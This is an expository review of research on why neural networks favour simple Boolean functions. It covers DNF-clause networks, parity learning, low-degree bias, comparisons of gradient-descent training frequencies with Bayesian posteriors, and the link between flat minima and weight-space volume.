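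Each hidden unit represents one clause. A weight of 1 requires the input bit to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 means the bit has no effect. The threshold term is 1 minus the number of positive weights, so the unit's weighted sum is 1 minus the number of violated requirements. The ReLU then outputs 1 if the input meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For the clause "x1 and not x2", the sum is x1 − x2, which is positive only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The second layer takes the OR of the clauses and can negate the result.

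The number of nonzero first-layer weights is therefore the length of the formula, and a function's DNF length is the fewest such weights that can compute it. For n = 3 and n = 4, the prior falls roughly exponentially with DNF length, as one would expect in a network made of DNF clauses. Mingard found a much weaker relation with LZ complexity. Four-bit parity is one of the 631 functions that never appeared. It needs eight clauses of four bits, and the network has only eight hidden units, so every weight must be exactly right. Its prior is 8!/3^32, or about 2 × 10^(−11), which is about 700,000 times smaller than if all 65,536 functions were equally likely.

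These weights cannot change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply, and Mingard used a Monte Carlo method. At each step, the algorithm proposes changing one weight at random. It accepts any change that lowers the training error and almost never accepts one that raises it. After many steps, this approximates a draw from the Bayesian posterior. The experiments used n = 7, 128 hidden units and training sets of 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 rows, with ten random choices of rows for each size.

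Test accuracy fell as the target's DNF length rose. The network eventually learned parities of up to four of the input bits. For parities of six and seven bits, it never did better than chance, however much data it had.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped greatly with short formulas. In this network it penalizes nonzero weights, and Mingard derives that it multiplies the posterior probability of a function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the DNF length and λ is the strength of the penalty. The derivation assumes that the shortest formula for each function dominates all longer formulas for the same function. With λ = 0.01, the network learned "single bit" perfectly from 64 examples. For the parity of four bits, it found the eight clauses of the shortest formula. It nearly matched an exhaustive search for the shortest formula consistent with the data, but only for parities of up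 to four bits. For larger parities, weight decay could not make up for the tiny prior.

More training data lowered test accuracy on the seven-bit parity. Mingard explains this with the four-bit parity, whose truth table is 0110 1001 1001 0110. If the training set is the first four rows, the shortest formula that fits them repeats 0110 throughout and gets a third of the other rows right. If the training set is the first eight rows, the shortest formula repeats 01101001 and gets every remaining row wrong.

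The same happens when only one row is missing. All its neighbours, the inputs that differ from it in one bit, have the opposite label. If the missing label is 1, labelling the row 0 removes a clause. If the missing label is 0, labelling the row 1 shortens each neighbour's clause by one bit. Either way, the wrong label makes the formula n bits shorter, so the preference for short formulas, which helps with "single bit", does worse than random guessing here.

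This network exaggerates some features of ordinary ones. Adding hidden units can only add clauses, so its prior concentrates on constant functions as the network grows, while the prior of an ordinary network depends much less on width. Mingard also trained standard ReLU networks of the same width with stochastic gradient descent. The results were similar, except that the standard networks learned the longer parities more easily. So DNF length is a good guide to which functions are hard for ordinary networks to learn, but it overstates the difficulty of parity.

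### Low degree and low sensitivity

Separate research describes the networks' preference in terms of Fourier degree. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) proposed that gradient descent learns products of few bits first and uses a larger product only when it is needed to fit the data. They tested this by keeping one input bit fixed during training, so the training data contain no information about that bit's effect.

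In one example from Abbe and colleagues, with bits written as ±1, the target is x2x3 when x1 = 1 and x3x4 when x1 = −1. Suppose x2 is always 1 in the training data. Then x2x3 and x3 are equal on that data, and the network could learn either. A preference for low degree leads it to learn x3, which is wrong whenever x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, a quarter of all inputs. They measure the error as half the mean squared difference between the learned and the true output. Each wrong answer contributes half of 2², or 2, so the error here is one half. In general, the error should equal the influence of the fixed bit, which is the share of inputs on which flipping the bit changes the target. The influences of all the bits add up to the sensitivity.

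Abbe and colleagues tested this prediction on an 11-bit target in which three bits select a window of up to three other bits, and the output is the majority of the bits in the window. They fixed each of the eight non-selecting bits in turn and averaged over 40 training runs. For a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), the error closely matched the fixed bit's influence. The MLP-Mixer had a weaker preference for lower-degree terms. With the sixth bit fixed at 1, it gave about equal weight to the constant term and to x6, which has higher degree.

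Their proof covers only linear models, so for the other networks the low-degree bias was a hypothesis backed by experiments. A follow-up, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), made the hypothesis more precise with the "minimum degree-profile interpolator", which fits the training data while putting as little weight as possible on high-degree products. When some bits are fixed in training, substituting their values into the target gives this interpolator.

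Theory explains this order of learning for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Training breaks the target into parities of subsets of the bits, which the network learns at different speeds. Mingard writes that the speed falls as the subset grows, so the network learns a single bit or a small XOR early and the parity of all n bits last. Mingard also cites Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found that transformers learn low-sensitivity functions more readily than others.

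Abbe and colleagues also proved a limit based on noise stability, the correlation between a function's outputs before and after each input bit flips with a small probability δ. For a parity of k bits, noise stability is (1 − 2δ)^k, so with δ = 0.1 it is 0.8 for one bit and 0.21 for seven. If a target's noise stability shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, and the input also contains n irrelevant bits, noisy gradient descent cannot learn the target in polynomial time. This holds for any fully connected architecture whose random initialization treats all input bits alike.

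### Perceptrons and transformers on noisy parity

Parity is harder for some networks to learn than for others. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared multilayer perceptrons and transformers on d-bit inputs, where the label is the parity of half the bits. The networks were trained for up to 10,000 steps, with 256 examples per step.

With 8,000 training examples, both networks learned the rule perfectly up to d = 16. There are 65,536 strings of 16 bits, so they inferred the rule from about an eighth of them. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron reached d = 22. The transformer did worse with more data, and Paren repeated the transformer runs with the number of steps proportional to the number of examples. The transformer's accuracies at d = 18 were as follows.

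| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, proportional steps | Test accuracy, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not run | not run | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the training labels but did not learn the rule. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit even the training set in 10,000 steps, but it reached a perfect score with 100,000. So more data slowed training without making the rule unlearnable. At d = 22, test accuracy was only 70.2% even after 300,000 steps on 240,000 examples.

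Paren then made the labels noisy, so that they matched the parity in only 60% to 90% of cases. The perceptron often memorized the noise, while the transformer was better at ignoring it and learning the parity. But the transformer lost more accuracy than the perceptron as the number of bits grew. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron and also used weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a lower learning rate.

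In another experiment, the input contained one parity that always matched the label and five shorter ones that each matched it 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the shorter parities had four or six input bits each, both networks struggled to use the reliable parity if it had ten or more bits, although they had learned parities with d = 16 when trained on those alone. The shorter parities offer an easier way to reduce the loss, and they add input bits that the network has to search through.

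The experiments on parity show that a short program does not make a function easy to learn. Networks learn a function most readily when its output depends on few bits and flipping a single bit usually leaves it unchanged, which also means that most of its Fourier weight is on small products. But a preference for low degree does not fully explain what they learn. At d = 16, the networks learned a product of eight bits. A polynomial of degree six could almost certainly have fit the 8,000 labels, since there are 14,893 products of at most six of the sixteen bits, so a strict preference for the lowest degree would have ruled out the correct rule. The number of terms also seems to matter, because the parity is a single product and the polynomial would need thousands.

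The result is similar for DNF length. The eight-bit parity needs a DNF formula of length 1,024, which is long for such a regular function but far shorter than the roughly 64,000 needed to list every training example labelled 1.

### Simple in which language?

All these measures depend on a choice of description. DNF formulas use AND, OR and negation, but one could just as well write a function as an XOR of clauses, each an AND of input bits. Then the parity of seven bits is x1 XOR x2 XOR ... XOR x7, with length 7, while the OR of the seven bits is very long because it is the XOR of all 127 possible clauses.

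| Function of seven bits | Length as an OR of ANDs | Length as an XOR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 7 | 448 |
| Parity | 448 | 7 |

A learner that favoured parity over OR would have a bias towards simplicity in the second language and against it in the first.

Sterkenburg (2026) turns this into a general objection in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical chapter on an idealized method of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some researchers treat it as an ideal that successful learning methods approximate. Sterkenburg points out that one can turn any probability distribution into a code in which more probable outcomes have shorter descriptions, as in the argument for the simplicity-bias bound. Every predictor therefore favors simplicity by some standard, so calling its bias a preference for simplicity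 does not justify it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, depends on the programming language. The usual defence is that switching between two given languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, which matters less as strings get longer. But Sterkenburg notes that for any single string, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes. The defence is therefore weak for a 128-bit truth table, which is a single short string.

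Sterkenburg directs the objection at the claim by Mingard, Rees and colleagues that networks resemble Solomonoff induction. He accepts that the networks' prior tracks LZ complexity and that this may be significant. But he doubts that it helps to treat this prior as a stand-in for a universal one, and says that identifying the bias "can only be a starting point". He thinks the next question is which kinds of data the bias is appropriate for.

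One can reply that the bias is an empirical finding, whatever one calls it. Researchers chose LZ complexity, sensitivity and DNF length without fitting them to the network's probabilities, so the probabilities might not have correlated with them. For tanh networks with large weights, the correlation with LZ complexity is in fact much weaker. The code that Sterkenburg describes is built from the probabilities themselves, so it always agrees with them. A correlation with a measure fixed in advance is therefore a fact about the networks that does not hold for all learners.

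This reply defends the bias as a description of what networks learn, but gives no reason to expect it to improve performance. The two sides nearly agree on that point. Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of deep networks to the combination of architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data, and Mingard writes in the thesis that a bias improves performance only when it matches the target. The bias hurts performance when the target is seven-bit parity. Mingard also cites an argument by Goldblum and colleagues that real-world data from many fields share a low underlying complexity, so one bias can suit them all. Experiments on truth tables cannot test that argument, because the experimenter chooses the target.

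## Which Boolean functions gradient descent finds

Researchers can train a network on any truth table they like. With up to four input bits, they can use every possible function as a target. With seven, they can still run a trained network on all 128 inputs to determine exactly which function it computes, but they can only sample from the functions that training might have found.

Listing every training frequency would take a lot of work even at n = 4, because the frequencies depend on the training set. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 rows and 256 ways to label them, which makes about 3.3 million training sets, and each one needs many training runs.

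### Every function of four bits as a target

Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, trained a network with seven hidden units on all 65,536 functions of four bits. For each function, Franco used a random half of the rows for training, a quarter to choose when to stop, and the last quarter to measure accuracy. The complexity measure was the share of pairs of inputs differing in one bit that have different outputs. This equals the sensitivity divided by n, so it is 0 for a constant function and 1 for parity.

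| Complexity | Number of functions | Accuracy on unseen rows | Passes through the data until training error fell to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 0.83 | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 0.65 | 67 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 0.55 | 88 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 0.46 | 114 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 0.41 | 137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 0.40 | 158 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 0.35 | 195 |
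| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 208 |

The average accuracy over all functions is 0.50, as the "no free lunch" theorems imply, and Franco gave a simple proof. Two functions that differ on a single row give identical training data when the learner trains on all the other rows. The learner therefore makes the same prediction for the missing row, which is right for one function and wrong for the other. All functions can be paired in this way. The network's high accuracy on simple functions must therefore be offset by below-chance accuracy on others, and it did worse than chance in the groups between 0.5 and 0.9, which contain two thirds of all functions.

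Franco also trained networks with 2 to 29 hidden units on all 512 functions of eight bits that depend only on the number of 1s in the input. Very large networks improved accuracy only for functions with a complexity below about 0.3. Franco interpreted this to mean that extra units add many more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones, an early version of the volume explanation.

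In these experiments, Franco measured how well the network predicted each target, but did not count how often training ended at each function.

With two input bits, researchers often train on all four rows of XOR. Only one Boolean function fits them all, so a run either finds it or fails. In *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019), a network with two hidden units sometimes got stuck on a plateau of the loss, depending on where it started. When it converged, it reached one of two functions from a larger family that treats the inputs as probabilities. The paper doesn't fully explain why the other members of the family never appeared. Training frequencies describe only the starts from which training succeeds, since they leave out runs that get stuck.

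### Half of a seven-bit truth table

Mingard and colleagues trained the ten-layer tanh networks whose prior they had measured at n = 7, starting from random weights with a standard deviation σ_w of 1 or 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior spreads its probability almost evenly over all levels of complexity, while at σ_w = 8 it puts most of it on complex functions. Each network learned from 64 of the 128 rows of a target function's truth table until it made no training errors. They recorded which function the network computed, that function's LZ complexity, and its error on the other 64 rows. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target.

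At σ_w = 1, the function that the networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while at σ_w = 8 they typically found functions more complex than the target. Both kinds of network fitted the training rows perfectly, so their functions differed only on the unseen rows.

A function can fit the training data and still be simpler than the target. Suppose the target outputs 1 on six scattered rows of its truth table and 0 on the rest. If the training data is a random half of the table, about three of the six will be missing from it. A function that outputs 0 on those three and matches the target everywhere else fits the training data and has a simpler truth table.

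On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks had much lower error than the σ_w = 8 networks. The gap narrowed as the target grew more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions that fit the data performed at chance on every target.

According to the preprint, Mingard and colleagues drew a new training set of 64 rows for every run, so the 1,000 functions come from a mixture of training sets. Because the training frequency P_SGD(f|S) is defined for a fixed S, they repeated the experiment with one representative training set for all 1,000 runs and found qualitatively similar results. They made their targets by placing a chosen number of 1s at random positions in the table. Their simple targets are therefore mostly tables with far more of one output than the other, and a network can do well on these just by giving the more common output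 most of the time.

Some experiments avoid the second problem by using targets that repeat a short pattern. One of these also separates the prior from simplicity. Its target, the five-bit table that repeats 1001, has a low LZ complexity but never appeared in 10^8 random draws from the σ_w = 1 network. This target should be easy to learn if training simply favours tables that compress well, but hard if training follows the prior. When the network learned from 16 of the 32 rows, it did not generalize very well, which is consistent with the prior. On five-bit parity, the network did worse than random guessing.

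At n = 7, with 100 training rows, the same kind of network generalized well on both the repeated 1001 and parity. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. The 28 unseen rows leave 2^28 functions that fit the training data, compared with 2^16 in the five-bit experiment, so having fewer candidates can't be the reason.

### Limiting the complexity of the functions

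To test how much of the σ_w = 1 network's success comes from avoiding complex functions, Mingard and colleagues trained it on 100 rows and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. They did the same for the learner that chooses uniformly.

The uniform learner did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Its error then grew roughly linearly as they raised the limit. A standard counting argument explains this. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If about 2^K functions have a complexity of at most K, the expected number of such wrong functions that survive the data is at most

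2^K × (1 − ε)^m.

This drops below one when ε exceeds 1 − 2^(−K/m). With 100 examples and a limit of K = 30, functions with error rates above about 19% are unlikely to fit all the examples. With a limit of K = 100, the threshold rises to 50%, which is no better than guessing. So even a learner with no other preference can generalize from 100 examples if it considers only simple functions.

Raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the σ_w = 1 network, because it rarely found complex functions. In the example that Mingard and colleagues plotted, the two kinds of network found almost entirely separate sets of functions. Among 10,000 samples, the functions found by the σ_w = 1 network had LZ complexities up to about 70, while those found by the σ_w = 8 network started at about 70. On this scale, the constant functions have a complexity of 7, and the most complex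 of 10^8 random tables has a complexity of 179.

### Predicting the trained functions without training

If training behaves like random sampling, one should be able to predict its results from the prior and the target alone. For a given training set, the posterior is P(f)/P(S) for every function that fits and 0 for the rest. Averaging over all training sets of m rows replaces this all-or-nothing condition with a likelihood, the chance that the function happens to fit, so

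average P_B(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S),

where ε(f) is the share of all 128 rows on which f differs from the target.

Suppose a function differs from the target on five of the 128 rows, and the training set contains 64 rows. The function fits the training set only if all five rows are among the 64 unseen ones, which has a probability of about 1 in 35. With ten wrong rows, the probability is about 1 in 1,500. The formula (1 − ε)^m treats the training rows as independent draws and gives a higher probability, 1 in 13 for five wrong rows.

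Nobody can add this up over 10^38 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity. For each complexity K, they looked for the functions closest to the target and averaged the likelihood of the best five. The search covered every function with up to five wrong rows, about 276 million in all, plus a sample of more distant ones. Their prediction is

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m over the five best functions of complexity K.

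The likelihood depends only on the target and the number of training rows. It peaks near the target's complexity, and more data makes the peak sharper. The prior P(K) depends only on the network. At σ_w = 1 the prior is nearly flat, so the prediction stays close to the likelihood. At σ_w = 8 it rises steeply with K, which shifts the prediction towards complex functions.

For example, suppose the best functions that are 50 units more complex than the target have ten wrong rows. With 64 training rows, the data reduce their weight relative to the target by a factor of about 1,500. Under a flat prior, this penalty is decisive. If the prior grows as 2^(0.3K), it raises their relative weight by a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000, so they end up with more weight than the target.

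Mingard and colleagues compared the predictions with the functions found in 1,000 training runs. They varied the number of training rows and used targets with LZ complexities from 31.5 to 143.5. The predicted distributions over complexity resembled the measured ones for both values of σ_w. Using the single best function or the best fifty instead of the best five changed little.

The agreement is impressive for such a crude formula, but it is hard to say why it works. The formula applies the likelihood of the five best functions to the prior of the whole group, even though most functions in a group are far from the target. Mingard and colleagues justify the approximation by its success and write that it would be interesting to justify it in advance. They also compare only complexities, so the distributions could match even if training and the posterior favoured quite different functions, provided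 those functions were equally complex.

### Comparing the two probabilities directly

A stricter test compares P_B(f|S) and P_SGD(f|S) for each function. Valle Pérez and colleagues first tried this in 2018, using networks with two hidden layers of 40 units and a seven-bit target with LZ complexity 84. They estimated the posterior with the approximation for infinitely wide networks and averaged both probabilities over training sets. For two variants of gradient descent, the probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. The comparison excludes plain SGD because it never reached zero training error on this target. The estimated posterior was also somewhat unreliable because the numerical method seemed to overestimate probabilities.

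Mingard and colleagues did not need this approximation in their 2019 experiment. They used a network of the same size and trained it with plain SGD on 32 of the 128 rows of a relatively simple target, stopping as soon as it made no errors. They obtained the posterior by running Guess and Check with the same network and data. Most of the functions in their sample had very similar probabilities under both methods.

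Thirty-two rows leave 2^96 functions that fit, so two unrelated methods would hardly ever find the same ones. The result is therefore strong evidence that training and random sampling share a bias towards particular functions. But random sampling is practical only if random weights have a reasonable chance of fitting the data. Functions drawn uniformly would match 32 given labels about once in four billion draws, and this network would need even more draws for labels that its random weights produce less often than that. The experiment therefore had to use an easy target, and its results don't cover functions too rare to appear in either sample.

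For harder targets, Mingard and colleagues returned to very wide networks. They trained only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer, using squared-error loss. The last layer is a linear model, so this procedure samples from the Bayesian posterior. They compared the results with those from fully trained networks that had ten layers of 64 units. The targets had LZ complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, with 32, 64 or 100 training rows. The distributions matched closely in all cases, although they again compared only complexities.

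Squared error also changes what counts as fitting the data. With Guess and Check, a network fits if each raw output is on the correct side of zero. Squared error requires each raw output to be close to a target value, such as −1 or 1, and this makes the initial weights matter more. The prior of a ReLU network hardly depends on σ_w, yet in the journal's *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues report that ReLU networks trained with squared error generalized worse when σ_w was larger, while those trained with cross-entropy loss still generalized well.

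The approximation for very wide networks suggests why larger initial outputs can lead to worse generalization. Multiplying all raw outputs at the start by 8 leaves the prior over Boolean functions, P(f), unchanged, but it changes the posterior once the outputs on the training rows have to equal −1 or 1. On an unseen row, the output is a mean that does not depend on the initial scale, plus a random part proportional to that scale. If the mean is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign is wrong about 2% of the time. Multiplying the initial outputs by 8 raises the standard deviation to 4, and the sign is then wrong about 40% of the time. The Bayesian posterior for squared error therefore gets worse too, so such networks can generalize poorly even if training still resembles Bayesian sampling. Since P(f) is the same at both scales, it is not enough on its own to predict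 what these networks learn.

### Why training might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement with a heuristic argument. The volumes of different functions vary over many orders of magnitude. The sizes of their basins of attraction probably do too, and functions with larger volumes should tend to have larger basins. Gradient descent may distort the probabilities, but a distortion by a factor of 100 cannot reverse the order of two functions whose volumes differ by a factor of 10^10.

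The argument supports only a rough ranking. Among functions that fit the same data and have similar volumes, a factor of 100 could change which one training finds most often, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, the probabilities were roughly proportional, which is more than the argument can explain. They had no formal theory for this, but they suggest that SGD samples weights more or less uniformly from the region that fits the data.

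A little bookkeeping shows what such a theory would have to explain. A share P(S) of random starts already fits the training data. If training stops immediately for those starts, their functions follow the posterior exactly. If every run succeeds, then

P_SGD(f|S) = P(S) × P_B(f|S) + (1 − P(S)) × A(f),

where A(f) is the share of the remaining runs that end at f. In the two-input perceptron with one training example, P(S) is 1/2, so half of the agreement is automatic. With dozens of training rows, P(S) is usually tiny. Almost every run has to travel to the fitting region, and any agreement with the posterior has to come from A(f).

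A run that stops as soon as it fits the data ends just inside the border of the fitting region. How often training finds a function then depends on how much of that border the function occupies, which may not be proportional to its volume. This explains why, in the perceptron with the example 10→1, training finds "first and not second" three times as often as "first input", although both have the same volume. "First and not second" occupies all of the border where w2 is negative, while "first input" touches the border only at the point where both weights are zero.

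In two dimensions, a function can easily be cut off from the border. In networks with thousands of weights, nearly all of a region's volume tends to lie close to its surface, so volume and border may be more closely related. This plausible but unproven explanation could help account for the results at n = 7.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

The strongest version of the volume hypothesis is that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose call this "likely false for real-world neural networks". One reason is that even within a single valley of the loss, gradient descent produces a different distribution of weights from the posterior, and this happens even when the loss is quadratic.

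Let the loss be L(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, follows dθ/dt = −Hθ. Its solution is

θ(t) = exp(−Ht) θ(0).

In a direction with curvature h, the distance from the minimum shrinks by a factor of e^(−ht) by time t. If the starting weights follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, they are still Gaussian at time t, with standard deviation σe^(−ht) in that direction.

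Bayesian sampling multiplies the initial density by e^(−βL), where β sets how strongly it penalizes loss. The result is also Gaussian, with standard deviation 1/√(1/σ² + βh). The following example uses σ = 1 and t = 2, with β chosen so that the two methods give the same standard deviation at a curvature of 1.

| Curvature of the direction | Standard deviation at the start | After gradient flow | Under Bayesian sampling |
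|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.068 |

In the steepest direction, gradient flow leaves a distribution about 200 times narrower than Bayesian sampling does. Changing β cannot make the two methods agree in directions with different positive curvatures. They agree in a direction with curvature h only if e^(2ht) = 1 + βhσ², which holds for at most one positive h for given t and β. Gradient flow therefore does not sample weights in proportion to volume, either at a given loss or below a loss threshold.

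This refutes the strong hypothesis as a general claim about weights, but the training frequency measures how often training finds each function, regardless of which weights compute it. If all the weights near the bottom of the valley compute the same Boolean function, their distribution within the valley does not affect that function's frequency.

The row with zero curvature shows a second limit of the counterexample. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, many directions have zero curvature because moving along them changes no output on the training data. Moving along them can still change the outputs on unseen inputs, so these directions affect which function the model learns. Gradient flow leaves the weights at their random initial values in these directions, and in the curved directions it moves them to the only values that fit the data. If the initial weights are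 drawn from a Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation in every direction, conditioning that prior on a perfect fit gives the same distribution over weights. After enough time, gradient flow on a linear model with squared error therefore samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. This is why Mingard and colleagues could use a trained last layer to calculate the posterior.

So a quadratic loss can produce a mismatch or perfect agreement, depending on whether training has finished and whether one looks at curved or flat directions. Neither result automatically carries over to real networks, because they are not linear in their weights. The valleys in their loss bend, and the curvature changes along them.

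Scherlis and Belrose fall back on a weaker hypothesis, that training reaches a low-loss region with a probability proportional to that region's prior volume. Within a region, the distribution can be as distorted as in the table. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds a suitable amount of random noise to each step. This method would satisfy the strong hypothesis in principle, but it would take unrealistically long to reach the right distribution.

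The weaker hypothesis is only about the choice between regions, so it cannot always predict how often training finds each Boolean function. In the perceptron example, the weights that fit 10→1 form a single connected region that contains all three possible functions, so the hypothesis does not predict how often training finds each one. The same may be true of larger networks trained on half of a truth table, if the weights can change continuously from one function to another while still fitting the training rows.

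### Does one small network show enough?

The *Peer Review File* also contains a long dispute about how far the n = 7 results extend. Referee 2 objected that nobody uses a network with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units in practice. The referee thought that the question in the paper's title should have been about that one network, and that the results on images were too preliminary to support a broader claim.

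Mingard and colleagues replied that they had chosen a small system on purpose, as physicists do with the Ising model. Their network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so the question of why it usually doesn't still applies. They also pointed to the calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave very similar posteriors. The referee did not change position. In a later round, Mingard and colleagues added a test with 128 input bits. A network with ordinary initial weights generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger σ_w did not generalize on either.

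Two other referees recommended publication. Referee 3 liked the use of a toy problem but asked for a statistical test of whether the predicted and measured distributions matched. The final supplement includes several. Referee 4 found the Boolean analysis sound but doubted that it addressed an open question, since existing theory gives the generalization error of infinitely wide networks in terms of how well the network's inductive bias matches the target. Mingard and colleagues answered that this theory can be used to calculate the error but does not yet explain why the bias matches the target. They argued that explaining this also requires looking at the functions that training could have found but didn't.

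The reply answers the objection about width well but is less convincing about architecture, because all the networks in the Boolean experiments are fully connected. The 128-bit test measures generalization. It does not extend the evidence on training frequencies, because nobody can write out a truth table with 2^128 rows to identify the function a network has learned. Ard Louis of the University of Oxford co-authored all three papers that compare the two probabilities on Boolean functions, so a replication by an unrelated group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

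## Flatness and its relation to volume

At n = 7, gradient descent and random sampling tend to produce the same functions, which suggests that volume largely determines how often training finds each function. Gradient descent may instead favour flat minima, but this explanation is hard to separate from the first because a flat minimum usually has more low-loss weights around it. However, flatness describes the loss around a single point, while a function's volume includes every weight setting that computes it.

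### Two measures of flatness

The Hessian of the loss has one eigenvalue for each of the N weights. Near a minimum, moving a distance d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hd², so a minimum is flat if its eigenvalues are small and sharp if they are large. Researchers often report only the largest eigenvalue or the product of the 50 largest. Training also tends to stop at points that are not true minima, where some eigenvalues are negative, and most measures leave out the negative eigenvalues.

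Hessians are expensive to compute for large networks. Keskar and colleagues therefore introduced a cheaper measure, the worst increase in the loss within a small box around the solution. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, write it as

sharpness = 100 × max [L(w′) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w)),

where the maximum is over all weights w′ in a box of size ζ around w. Flatness is 1/sharpness. For a very small box around a minimum, sharpness is roughly 100 × ζ²h_max / (2(1 + L(w))), where h_max is the largest eigenvalue. This approximation treats the box as a ball, although the corners of a box lie further out, so the two measures don't agree exactly. Sharpness values are comparable only if they come from the same box size and the same method of searching for the maximum.

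### From curvature to volume

Suppose the loss near a minimum is exactly quadratic. In coordinates x_1, ..., x_N along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, it is

L = ½(h_1x_1² + ... + h_Nx_N²).

The weights with a loss of at most ε fill an ellipsoid, which extends a distance R_i = √(2ε/h_i) in direction i. Its volume is proportional to the product of these distances:

V = c_N × (2ε)^(N/2) / √(h_1 × ... × h_N),

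where c_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. Taking logarithms gives

ln V = constant − ½(ln h_1 + ... + ln h_N).

If one minimum is twice as wide as another in all N directions, its Hessian eigenvalues are a quarter as large and its volume is 2^N times larger.

When N is large, slight differences in width produce large differences in volume. The network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which several of the n = 7 experiments use, has 2,001 weights, counting thresholds. In that network, a minimum 10% wider than another in every direction has about 10^83 times the volume. If Zipf's law holds for all seven-bit functions, their priors span about 39 orders of magnitude, and a difference in width of less than 5% in every direction could produce a ratio that large.

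The largest eigenvalue alone can rank minima by volume in the wrong order. Suppose one minimum has one eigenvalue of 100 and 2,000 eigenvalues of 1, while another has 2,001 eigenvalues of 2. The first is 50 times sharper by the largest eigenvalue, but its volume is about 10^300 times larger.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimate volumes without assuming a quadratic loss. They pick random directions, measure how far they can go in each before the network's behaviour changes by more than a set amount, and average the N-th powers of these distances, where N is the number of parameters. The average is correct in principle but almost always comes out far too low, because most of the volume lies in rare directions with very long distances, which random sampling misses. For example, suppose an ellipsoid has a radius of 1 along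 about half of its 2,001 axes and 10 along the rest. Nearly every random direction gives a radius of about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of about 3.2. An estimate from typical directions is therefore too small by about 700 orders of magnitude.

To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, using the full Hessian to choose these directions hardly helped, but using only its diagonal entries helped a lot, which surprised them. They suggest that the flattest directions at the solution may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. So even a complete list of eigenvalues can give a poor estimate of the region's size.

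### The same function can be flat or sharp

Consider a network with one hidden weight w1, one output weight w2 and the loss ½(w1w2 − 1)². All weights with w1w2 = 1 fit perfectly and compute the same function. At each of these solutions, the Hessian has the eigenvalues 0 and w1² + w2². The non-zero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The increase in the loss within a small box differs too, unless the sides of the box are proportional to the weights:

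| Measure of sharpness | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100 |
| Worst increase if each weight moves by up to ζ | 2ζ² | 51ζ² |
| Worst increase if each weight w moves by up to ζ(\|w\| + 1) | 8ζ² | 73ζ² |
| Worst increase if each weight w moves by up to ζ\|w\| | 2ζ² | 2ζ² |

The box in the third row is the one that Keskar and colleagues used. It reduces the discrepancy without removing it.

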